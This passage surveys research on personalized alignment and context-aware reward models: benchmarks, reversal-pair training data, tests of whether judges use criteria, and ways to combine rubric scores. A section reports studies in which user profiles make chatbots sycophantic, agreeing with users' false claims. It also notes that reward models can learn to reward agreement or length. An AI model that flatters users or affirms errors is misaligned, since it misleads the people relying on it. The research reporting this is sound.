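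A system can also ask for new comparisons instead of relying on old ones. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) have the model write 20 to 40 answers to one prompt. The system shows the user its current best guess alongside the answer that could still be better by the widest margin. After each choice, it discards every set of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice, and it stops when no other answer could be much better than its best guess. The method needs few questions because it assumes that every choice is free of error. If a user changes their mind about close pairs, one inconsistent choice could rule out the right answer.

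### Eight methods on the same data

Researchers often test these methods on different data, which makes their results hard to compare. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, ran eight methods, including unpersonalised baselines, on the same three datasets:

- **P-SOUPS** has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, level of information and style. At least one user disagrees with the others on every pair.
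- **Personal-LLM** uses eight existing reward models as its users. They disagree on 87% of pairs, but the minority reaches 30% of users on only 16%.
- **TL;DR** contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts by five real annotators, who disagree on 49% of pairs.

The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
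|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| One model trained on everyone | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One model given the user's ID as text | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| A separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared model with a learned vector per user | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Small network trained to learn from a few examples | 51% | 81% | 59% |
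| Similar past choices shown as examples | 48% | 51% | 49% |

Dong and colleagues report differences between methods of up to 36% when users strongly disagree, apparently referring to the gap on P-SOUPS between learned vectors (86%) and the user's ID (50%). With the real annotators, learned vectors beat the model trained on everyone by only 4 points. There was less to gain because each annotator agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time.

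Averages can hide what happens to people with unusual preferences. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The model trained on everyone predicted this user's choices 35% of the time, compared with 57% for the model with learned vectors and 71% for a separate model. VPL's accuracy matched that of the model trained on everyone to the nearest percentage point for each of the eight users, as one would expect if VPL's vectors had collapsed.

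The small network did best for new users. With 30 comparisons from a new Personal-LLM user, it reached 83%, close to the 85% that separate models reached with full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user scored 73%, no better than the model trained on all users. But Personal-LLM creates its new users by blending the original reward models, and their choices never contradict each other, so real users' preferences would probably be harder to learn.

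Dong and colleagues also report that personalization can cause "safety misalignment" of up to 20%. They fine-tuned a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on the preference data and compared its accuracy on RewardBench before and after. The results do not show that personalization caused the decline, because on P-SOUPS a single model trained on everyone's data lost more accuracy in safety and reasoning than separate models for each user. With the single model, safety accuracy fell from 92% to 70% and reasoning from 84% to 58%. With the separate models, they fell to 82% and 77%. The separate models' only 20-point fall was on ordinary chat, from 96% to 76%.

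The more likely cause is fine-tuning on data that rewards style and contains little about safety, and contradictory labels from different users may have made the problem worse. On TL;DR, separate models kept their safety accuracy. The test also measures whether a reward model ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one, not whether a chatbot trained with it behaves safely. A team should still run it on both the personalised model and an unpersonalised one trained on the same data.

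### Results with real people

The PRISM dataset (Kirk et al., 2024) is a harder test because it records real people's preferences between chatbot answers on varied topics. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained personalised reward models on data from 1,232 PRISM users, then adapted them to 139 others. Each training user had only about 22 comparisons, and each new user had about 15.

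An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices scored 77.9%, higher than all seven personalised versions. The best of these reached 74.3%, VPL reached 68.4%, and the worst, which trained a small network for each user, reached 52.8%. Another model trained on everyone's choices, which averaged its score over every word of the answer, reached only 62.1%, below five of the personalised versions. The way a model calculates its score can therefore matter more than whether it is personalised. The gap between the best two models is small relative to the variation between runs.

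Later benchmarks also give mixed results. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real users' questions and the requirements associated with them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet a user's requirements and another to avoid them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, scoring 72% to 76% across three subject areas without any information about the user. Among models the researchers fine-tuned, VPL averaged 64%, compared with 59% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model. Personalization thus helped when the underlying language model was the same, but not enough to match the strongest general models.

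This benchmark is not a good test of learning from past choices, because it has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt the personalised methods to it. General judges could also score well partly because the rejected answers were slightly worse overall. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0. Ma and colleagues left user profiles out of the main comparison because they found that adding raw profiles made ordinary reward models less accurate.

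*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained on human ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, similar to that of strong LLM judges. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. Their ratings may also be a poor target, since an annotator has to guess what somebody else would like. The paper suggests that the user should ideally be the judge.

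The large gains in simulations therefore do not carry over reliably to real people. Simulated users have sharply different, fixed preferences and can supply thousands of comparisons, while a real user might supply 20 and agree with the majority on most of them.

### When users are diverse enough to learn from

More users can partly make up for having few choices from each, if their preferences differ in useful ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) tries to explain the mixed results by working out when a low-rank reward model can learn individual preferences efficiently. The condition is that users' weights together cover every direction in the shared features that could change some user's best answer.

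In the earlier example with detail and warmth, suppose that none of the users cares about warmth. The system can't learn from their choices which answers are warm, so it will be unprepared for someone who cares about warmth even a little. Adding a thousand more users who care only about detail would not help. It also would not help if everyone valued detail and warmth in the same ratio and differed only in how strongly they felt. The system needs some users who care more about warmth, relative to detail, than others do.

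Kang measures performance by regret, which is how much worse the system's top-ranked answer is than the user's true favourite. If users are diverse enough, the total regret of a simple method that keeps refitting the model to all choices so far stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Kang proves that otherwise total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable regret, so halving $\varepsilon$ adds a constant number of comparisons instead of doubling the total.

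The theorem for fixed datasets does not assume diversity. It relies on technical conditions and assumes that each user's best answer always beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. The margin assumption is strong, since a chatbot can often write two answers a user would like about equally. The theory also gives little idea of how much data a real chatbot would need. In Kang's simulation of ten users, regret levelled off, but the run lasted 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 per user.

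### Predicting choices without writing better answers

Even an accurate personalised reward model may not improve the answers a user receives. Training a separate chatbot for each user would be too expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which steers one shared model as it writes. At each step, the system considers the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

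$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The first term measures how likely token $v$ is under the language model $\pi$, given the text so far, $y_{<t}$. The second is the user's reward for adding $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that reward.

The researchers checked whether this combined score still ranked a user's preferred answer above the rejected one. On a dataset of summaries, one method's reward model was right 82.6% of the time and the combined score about 81%. For another method, accuracy fell from 76.8% to between 50% and 55%, worse than the language model alone. Across methods, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the combined score's accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31. One likely reason is that the reward models learned from complete answers but had to score unfinished ones during decoding.

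A method that ranks existing answers well may not write good ones, so Rezk and colleagues built a test from researchers' abstracts and the titles of their papers. They measured how closely generated titles matched the real ones. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, showing the model examples of the user's past preferences worked better than every reward-guided method. With 7 billion parameters, it scored about 3 points higher than the best of those methods on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words.

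By contrast, showing past choices was the worst method in Dong and colleagues' comparison, scoring close to chance. There, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to predict a choice from three examples, whereas here newer models had to write something similar to what the user would write. Titles are also a narrow test, because a reward model can often pick the right one by matching it to the abstract's subject, without any information about the author's taste. High accuracy therefore need not reflect personalization.

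Personalised scoring seems more useful for choosing between finished answers than for guiding a model as it writes. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a personalised ranking model picked one. Its picks were closer to the reference text than those of four general reward models on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers used the ranking model to guide the language model as it wrote a single answer, the result on seven of the datasets was only about as good as picking from one to four finished answers. This suggests that a personalised score can be accurate but hard to use for guiding a model. But writing 64 answers for every request would be slow and expensive.

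### Profiles that encourage flattery

A profile can also lead a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from a user's past conversations were associated with more agreement in several models. But profiles did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building them, and information from past conversations did not increase agreement in GPT-5.1.

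The content of the profile may matter less than one would expect. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same queries with many different user profiles. Only 5.5% of the cases of flattery were specific to particular profiles, meaning that no more than a quarter of the profiles triggered them. Most cases occurred with most profiles. Some smaller models also flattered users in answers that had no obvious connection to the profile, so a developer who only looks for answers that mention personal details would miss much of the flattery.

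If almost any profile makes a chatbot more agreeable, inferring profiles more accurately will not solve the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same query with no profile, the user's own profile, and the profile of someone as different as possible. If the wrong profile increases agreement as much as the right one, the model is reacting to the presence of a profile rather than its contents.

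A chatbot makes a factual error when it agrees with a user who is wrong. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with long-term memory, tests for this error with questions that contain false statements related to the user's profile. For example, a chatbot with a stored memory that the user is a keen runner might accept a mistaken claim about training because it fits the user's interests. The benchmark also tests whether chatbots confirm memories they never stored and whether they endorse exaggerated value claims.

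Training on past choices could reinforce these errors if users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A reward model would then learn that agreement is part of the user's taste, and it would predict the user's choices more accurately even as the chatbot's answers became less reliable. LLM judges that favour personalised answers, like the one in the memory study, could make this worse. One safeguard is to let the profile influence only things like the level of detail or the choice of examples, and to apply the same standard of factual accuracy to everyone.

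## Training a reward model to use context and testing that it does

A criterion or profile can improve a prediction only if the reward model uses it. The model may still score answers by its usual standard even when given this context. Ordinary preference data does little to prevent or reveal this, because the same answer is usually preferred with or without the context.

### Why ordinary preference pairs do not teach the use of context

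Training changes a reward model only in ways that make the recorded choices more probable. Suppose an annotator was given the criterion "explains the steps clearly" and chose a clear, correct answer over a confused, wrong one. A model that scores answers on general quality might already rate the chosen answer 2 points higher, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13. Using the criterion could reduce the loss by at most that 0.13, so this example does little to teach the model to use it.

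If the data contains the two pizza essays twice, once for each student and with opposite preferences, a model that ignores the context will be wrong half the time. The best it can do is score the essays equally, for an average penalty of 0.69. To reduce the penalty to 0.13, a model has to score the preferred essay 2 points higher for each student, which requires using the context.

Tests have the same problem. Preference Bench contains 1,998 comparisons written by GPT-4, each with a criterion. Mistral RM, an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters, picked the right answer 89.4% of the time without the criterion and 91.5% with it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without it and 86.0% with it. A high score on this benchmark shows that a model can recognise a good answer, but is weak evidence that it used the criterion.

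Reward models can score solutions without even seeing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested this by deleting the question and leaving only the worked solution. This generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution did. A solution often reveals what the question was, so a model can probably learn to score solutions well while mostly ignoring the question.

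### Building pairs that reverse

Pitis and colleagues avoided this problem in the datasets that include the pizza essays, where every preference has a counterpart that reverses it. They built them in five steps:

1. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed those with an explicitly correct answer. About 42,000 remained.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo proposed two criteria and wrote an answer to suit each one. Both answers had to be good, and reasonable people had to be able to hold either criterion.
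3. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each proposal against five requirements, with instructions to expect most proposals to fail. About 32,000 prompts remained.
4. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it.
5. After another round of checks, the researchers dropped any prompt that had lost either half of its pair. This left 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

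The two criteria could not be direct opposites, such as brevity and detail, or refer only to superficial features. Otherwise, a model could have done well just by checking the length of the answers. To vary the criteria, the researchers used a list of 40 categories that GPT-4 had written, from humour to legal compliance. For each prompt they drew seven at random, dropped the one chosen most often so far and offered GPT-4 Turbo the other six.

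The researchers then compared 100 pairs of answers from each dataset themselves, without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 94% and 91%. People who had not designed the datasets might also agree less often.

Without context, nine models scored between 49% and 52% on these pairs, about what guessing would give, so the pairs are a good test of whether a model can use context. They are also fairly easy, because the researchers chose clear cases over realistic ones. The researchers kept only about 27% of the original prompts and had used GPT-4 Turbo to create the disagreement in each, so the datasets do not show how often context would change a preference in ordinary use.

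### Training on reversals

Pitis and colleagues created their context-aware reward model by fine-tuning Mistral RM on 33,667 comparisons: 10,167 with criteria, 10,167 with scenarios and 13,333 from UltraFeedback. They randomly took one side of each reversal pair, so the model could not reliably predict the winner from the answers alone. They gave the UltraFeedback comparisons generic contexts, such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", presumably so that the model would keep its general standards when the context added nothing.

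The researchers also trained versions on other data, including the Preference Collection, the training set for Preference Bench. It has criteria but was not designed around reversals. In the table, an asterisk marks a model trained on the same kind of data as the test.

| Training data added to Mistral RM | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 91.5% |
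| Preference Collection | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% | 97.6%* |
| Reversal pairs and UltraFeedback | 98.5%* | 96.2%* | 78.7% | 91.9% |
| All of these and Multifaceted data | 98.3%* | 96.2%* | 86.3%* | 96.5%* |

The most informative result is the rise in accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, which uses other researchers' data. The context is a system prompt, and the right answer is the one written for that prompt instead of a different one. The context-aware model had not trained on this data, but it did better than GPT-4 Turbo (64.0%) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (68.7%). It had therefore learned something more general than how to match answers to GPT-4 Turbo's criteria, although language models wrote both its training data and the benchmark data.

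Training on 40,000 comparisons from the Preference Collection helped much less with the reversal pairs and lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench. Attaching a criterion to every comparison was apparently not enough. Prometheus-2, a judge trained on 300,000 comparisons with criteria, scored only 79.9% on the criteria test, below the unmodified Mistral RM.

The method also worked on a smaller model. With the same training data, a Gemma 2B reward model improved from 76.1% to 96.8% on criteria and from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios. It improved less on Multifaceted Bench, from 59.7% to 68.1%, so a small model can learn to apply clear contexts but may transfer the skill less well.

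### Asking for random ratings and bad answers

Pitis and colleagues then added two unusual criteria to existing comparisons. One described a "game of nonsense" in which answers should not make sense and ratings should be random. The other asked for bad examples and told the model to give poor answers higher ratings. A model that followed the first would match the original labels about 50% of the time, and one that followed the second would do so much less often. These are the results on Preference Bench:

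| Model | No criterion | Random ratings | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 88.8% | 59.7% | 46.7% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 95.0% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.1% | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Context-aware reward model 7B | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 67.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
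| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

When asked for bad answers, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B Instruct made almost the same choices as usual. Prometheus-2 changed more but still usually picked the better answer, even though it was trained with criteria. The context-aware model did best, scoring 29.3% (lower is better), but it would have scored 8.7% if it had reversed all its usual choices.

Five of the nine models, including the context-aware one, followed this request less well on Chatbot Arena, which records real users' choices between chatbot answers. When asked for bad answers, UltraRM picked the user's favourite 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without that request. The context-aware model did so 51.8% of the time, and only GPT-4 Turbo (39.3%) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (35.2%) fell below 50%.

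The random-ratings test is harder to interpret because its criterion also says that answers should be nonsensical. A judge might reasonably prefer the less sensible answer, which could explain the 28.9% for Llama 3 70B Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo may have achieved its near-perfect result by giving both answers the lowest score because they made sense, since the researchers broke its ties at random.

The request for bad answers has a clearer right response, but it is unlike anything in the context-aware model's training data, where the answers to reversal pairs were all supposed to be good. A model that fails this test has not learned to follow every possible context, but it could still apply ordinary ones well.

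Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic version with health questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the answer the same, which should have reversed the verdict on whether the answer met the criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the verdict changed in 37.7% of cases.

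Some of the reversals may have been faulty, because another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers checked them only qualitatively. Bagaria and colleagues argue that model capacity does not explain the failures, but tests of one small judge can't establish that.

Commercial judges also have trouble separating a rubric's meaning from its numbering. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, so the verdicts should have been the same once converted back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement with the original verdicts never exceeded the level expected from repeating the test, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three benchmarks. A team could run this test on its own judge without collecting new labels.

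### Small gains on ordinary benchmarks

Pitis and colleagues added context to three existing benchmarks to measure how much it helps with ordinary comparisons. HHH has about 220 human comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and RewardBench has 2,985 on chat, safety and reasoning. They took 1,000 comparisons from the third, Chatbot Arena. Each cell shows accuracy without context, then with it.

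| Model | HHH | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena, guessed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 86.4% → 89.1% | 71.5% → 73.7% | 77.1% → 78.7% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 80.0% → 82.8% | 77.8% → 75.5% | 70.6% → 73.7% |
| Mistral RM 7B | 89.1% → 90.5% | 81.8% → 83.3% | 77.6% → 79.3% |
| Context-aware reward model 7B | 88.7% → 91.9% | 83.8% → 87.1% | 77.2% → 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 89.1% → 91.4% | 84.0% → 84.7% | 77.8% → 78.8% |
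| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.1% → 87.3% | 82.4% → 82.1% | 72.0% → 77.1% |

Most gains were between 1 and 3 points, and context made two models slightly worse on RewardBench. The context-aware model gained the most on HHH, but its 3.2-point gain there amounts to only about seven comparisons.

Some of the RewardBench gain comes from information that a deployed model would not have. The researchers wrote a context for each part of the benchmark, knowing what that part tested. The context for the part with harmful requests called for refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the context for the part with harmless requests that sound harmful called for a helpful answer. A deployed model would have to tell these requests apart itself, which is much of the difficulty.

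For Chatbot Arena, the users' reasons were unknown, so GPT-4 guessed a criterion from the prompt and the two answers. With this guess, the context-aware model got only nine more comparisons right per 1,000. GPT-4 first decided which answer it thought was better, then wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same decision. Even the small gain may therefore come from GPT-4's opinion of the answers rather than from recovering the user's criterion.

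With the guessed criteria, the unmodified Mistral RM scored 79.3% and the context-aware model scored 78.1%. The difference is small and could be chance, but it points to a risk. A model that follows context more closely will also follow a wrong guess more closely, so training it to use context makes it more important to infer the context correctly.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write a criterion after seeing which answer the user had chosen. With this criterion, the context-aware model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 90.9%. The criterion can reveal the choice, so this increase is not a fair estimate of the benefit of context. If a user picked an answer that contained a joke, GPT-4 might write that the answer should use humour. The model would then predict the choice correctly, even if the user had wanted accuracy or had picked at random.

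The 90.9% shows that one sentence is usually enough to point the model to the recorded answer. But when a reward model has to predict a new choice, nobody can look at that choice to write the criterion. The guessed criteria provided only about 7% of the improvement that came from knowing the choice. It would be fairer to ask users for their criteria before they see the answers, or to infer a criterion from one choice and use it to predict another by the same user.

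### RewardAnything and the limits of its benchmark

More recent work has moved from short criteria to general written principles. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers. They trained a reward model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a prompt and several answers together, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers.

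The researchers built the benchmark, RABench, by having ten language models answer prompts while trying to follow a given principle. Four strong LLM judges then scored the answers, and an algorithm combined their rankings. Two people checked each combined ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both considered valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairwise comparisons.

RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. Writing out reasoning before giving scores seems to help, because RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 73.9% without it.

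However, a version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles still scored 67.4%. Chance is 50%, so more than half of the full model's lead over chance does not depend on knowing the principle. The ten models that wrote the answers probably differ in ability, and a stronger model's answer may be better by most standards. RABench also uses new answers for each principle, so it does not test whether a judge reverses its preference between the same two answers when the principle changes.

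The labels may also favour some of the top scorers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which scored 80.7%, were two of the four judges whose rankings produced the labels. RewardAnything learned from similar combined rankings, so some of its success may come from learning to match those judges' rankings. The human checkers could reject a ranking but did not produce their own. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, a test with more direct human labels, which keeps only judgments on which all three annotators agreed. But its principles mostly cover flaws that nearly everyone dislikes, such as repetition and missing information, so it is also a weak test of whether preferences reverse.

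Another experiment gives better evidence that RewardAnything uses the principle. Yu and colleagues tested it on pairs in which the correct answer was short and the wrong one was long and neatly formatted. It chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle considered only accuracy and, as expected, notably less often when the principle gave length equal importance.

They also used RewardAnything to train a chatbot with 2,000 prompts and one written safety principle, without new preference labels. After training, the chatbot refused slightly fewer safe requests and more often offered an alternative when it refused an unsafe one. The demonstration is useful, although it tested only one principle.

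### RMGAP's four needs and four answers

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) returns to a design in which any of the answers can be the best one, depending on the prompt. For each of 1,097 original prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. Because the context is part of the prompt, an ordinary reward model can receive it in the format it was trained on.

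A model that ignored this context would rank the four answers in the same order every time. It would put the right answer first for one prompt in four and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, because its order for any two answers would be right under one prompt and wrong under another.

Zhou and Li tested 24 setups, using open models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

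| Model | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each answer as good or not | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

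The best models clearly use the context, but they choose the wrong answer from four about half the time. The last column shows how often a model ranked the answers identically under three wordings of the same need. Both large models' rankings were unstable across wordings when they ranked all four answers together, so much of the apparent sensitivity to context may be sensitivity to wording.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model preferred the wrong answer. Judges that gave whole-number scores often produced ties, and because ties count as errors here, some scored well below 50% on pairs. Mistral RM, the base for Pitis and colleagues' context-aware model, scored 50.0%. Since it had done much better on their criteria without extra training, the 50.0% may reflect a problem with how it was run or how it handled these prompts, as well as a failure to use context.

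It is also unclear how high a perfect judge could score. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, while people inspected 20% of the instances. A prompt may suit two of the answers about equally well, especially when it only hints at the style the user wants. Measuring human accuracy on the same comparisons would show how much of the remaining error comes from the models being tested.

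### Using context for the wrong reasons

Even when context changes a model's choices, the model may be using the wrong part of it. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and LLM judges user profiles with about 200 statements about the user's values and four about their style preferences. They balanced the comparisons so that a model without the profile should do no better than chance. The best model's accuracy was about 75% with the full profile and over 99% with only the relevant statements.

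The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant information. The gap still shows that a model can understand each statement but fail to identify the relevant one. When one answer fitted the user's values and the other their preferred style, all six models favoured style unless told which to prioritise. They still favoured style when the researchers gave equal numbers of statements about values and style, so the length of the profile was not the only cause.

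A model can also give context too much weight. In the memory study described earlier, people preferred the answer that used their stored memories in 45.0% of clear choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that a Skywork reward model picked that answer 81.1% of the time when it could see the memories and 19.6% when it could not. Seeing the memories lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 52.9%. The model had probably learned to reward answers that refer to information in the prompt, whether or not the user would want them to mention the memories.

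In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in reward models that receive a user's past choices as examples. On one dataset, adding these examples raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, so it was clearly using them. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

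Some predictions should stay the same, because one answer may be better for almost any user. But the small number of changes suggests that the models had learned to use other clues, such as a user's earlier questions. These clues can identify a user in the training data without showing what a new user likes.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to make a small temporary change to the model's weights for each user. For each past choice, the update is

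$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top,$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a learned direction linked to high reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the choice itself directly affects the later scores. The method was up to 5.85 points more accurate than the best alternative. A team using another method can still run the label swap as a check, ideally on comparisons where users with opposite tastes are known to disagree.

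## Turning several criteria into one reward

A judge may check an answer against five or twenty criteria, but training a chatbot usually requires a single number. How a developer combines the verdicts can change which answer wins, even if every verdict is correct.

### Adding up the points

The usual rule is the weighted sum introduced earlier, normally scaled so that the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

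$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The judge checks each criterion separately, setting $c_k(x,y)$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. *RAR^2* (2026) describes a version that leaves these weights out of the denominator, so an answer with no faults can still score 1.

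Suppose someone asks what to do about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for listing possible causes and 2 for advising them to rest. Answer A only tells them to call an ambulance. Answer B lists possible causes and advises rest but never mentions an ambulance. Both earn 5 points out of 10. If the rubric then gains a 2-point criterion, "suggests sitting down quietly", which B also meets, B leads by 7 to 5 out of 12, although neither answer has changed.

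B can make up for the missing ambulance because the other criteria together carry the same weight. Raising the weight of the ambulance criterion to 6 breaks the original tie, but the near-duplicate still puts B ahead by 7 to 6. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the ambulance criterion more weight than all the others combined, and raise it again whenever the rubric grew. It would be simpler to give no reward to an answer that leaves out the ambulance. With the original weights and the near-duplicate, A would then score 5 out of 12 and B would score 0.

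Researchers disagree about how to handle overlapping criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a model merge several candidate checklists, keeping the items that most of them contain and removing redundant ones. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from the perspective of several roles and removes only exact duplicates, because a concern that several roles raise independently may be important. Such repetition is a reasonable signal of importance, but giving one criterion a higher weight would be a more transparent way to use it than counting the same concern several times.

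Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. When a judge gives graded scores instead of a yes or no, its score may rise more when one criterion is met than when another is (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026). If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first has four times as much influence on the reward.

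### Overall judgments and fixed dimensions

A developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score instead of adding up points. The judge can then recognise that advice about chest pain is useless if it doesn't say to call an ambulance. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria or adjust the weights directly.

Another option is to score every answer on the same few dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The multi-objective reward models that Liu and colleagues describe learn to predict people's ratings on each dimension, and a further step combines the predicted scores into one. Because the dimensions apply to every prompt, a developer can collect many ratings for each and set the balance between them once. But the need for an ambulance would be only a small part of "helpfulness", and the model would have to work out its importance from the prompt.

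Fixed features can improve predictions of human choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) added four measurements to reward models trained on HH-RLHF: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. AUROC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But length and refusal are not standards of quality, so a reward model could predict choices better by using them and still reward a chatbot for padding its answers.

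### Whether judges keep criteria apart

Scoring criteria separately helps less if one strong impression affects all the scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has LLM judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests to reduce this effect.

LLM judges show a halo effect, but it may be no worse than people's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 judges on student essays that people had already scored for several traits. The researchers measured how strongly the trait scores correlated after allowing for the fact that good essays tend to be good in several ways. This correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges, about the same as for the more halo-prone of two groups of human raters, although the people and judges in that comparison scored different essays under different schemes.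 When both scored the same essays, the median judge had a correlation of 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 for the human raters, and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.53 to 0.59. No judge had a higher correlation than the more halo-prone human rater on either set.

A detailed rubric can also make the choice of judge less important. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small LLM judges gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less. But nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and a request for advice or for an essay would have no official answer.

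It is less clear whether people agree more about single criteria than about overall quality. In the study of similarity ratings described earlier, raters agreed somewhat more about form than about overall similarity. But Pan and colleagues found that much of the disagreement in MultiPref remained even within single criteria. Dhole and Agichtein cite a study in which scoring separate skills brought automatic evaluations closer to human judgments than coarse scores did, but that result does not show that people agreed more with one another.

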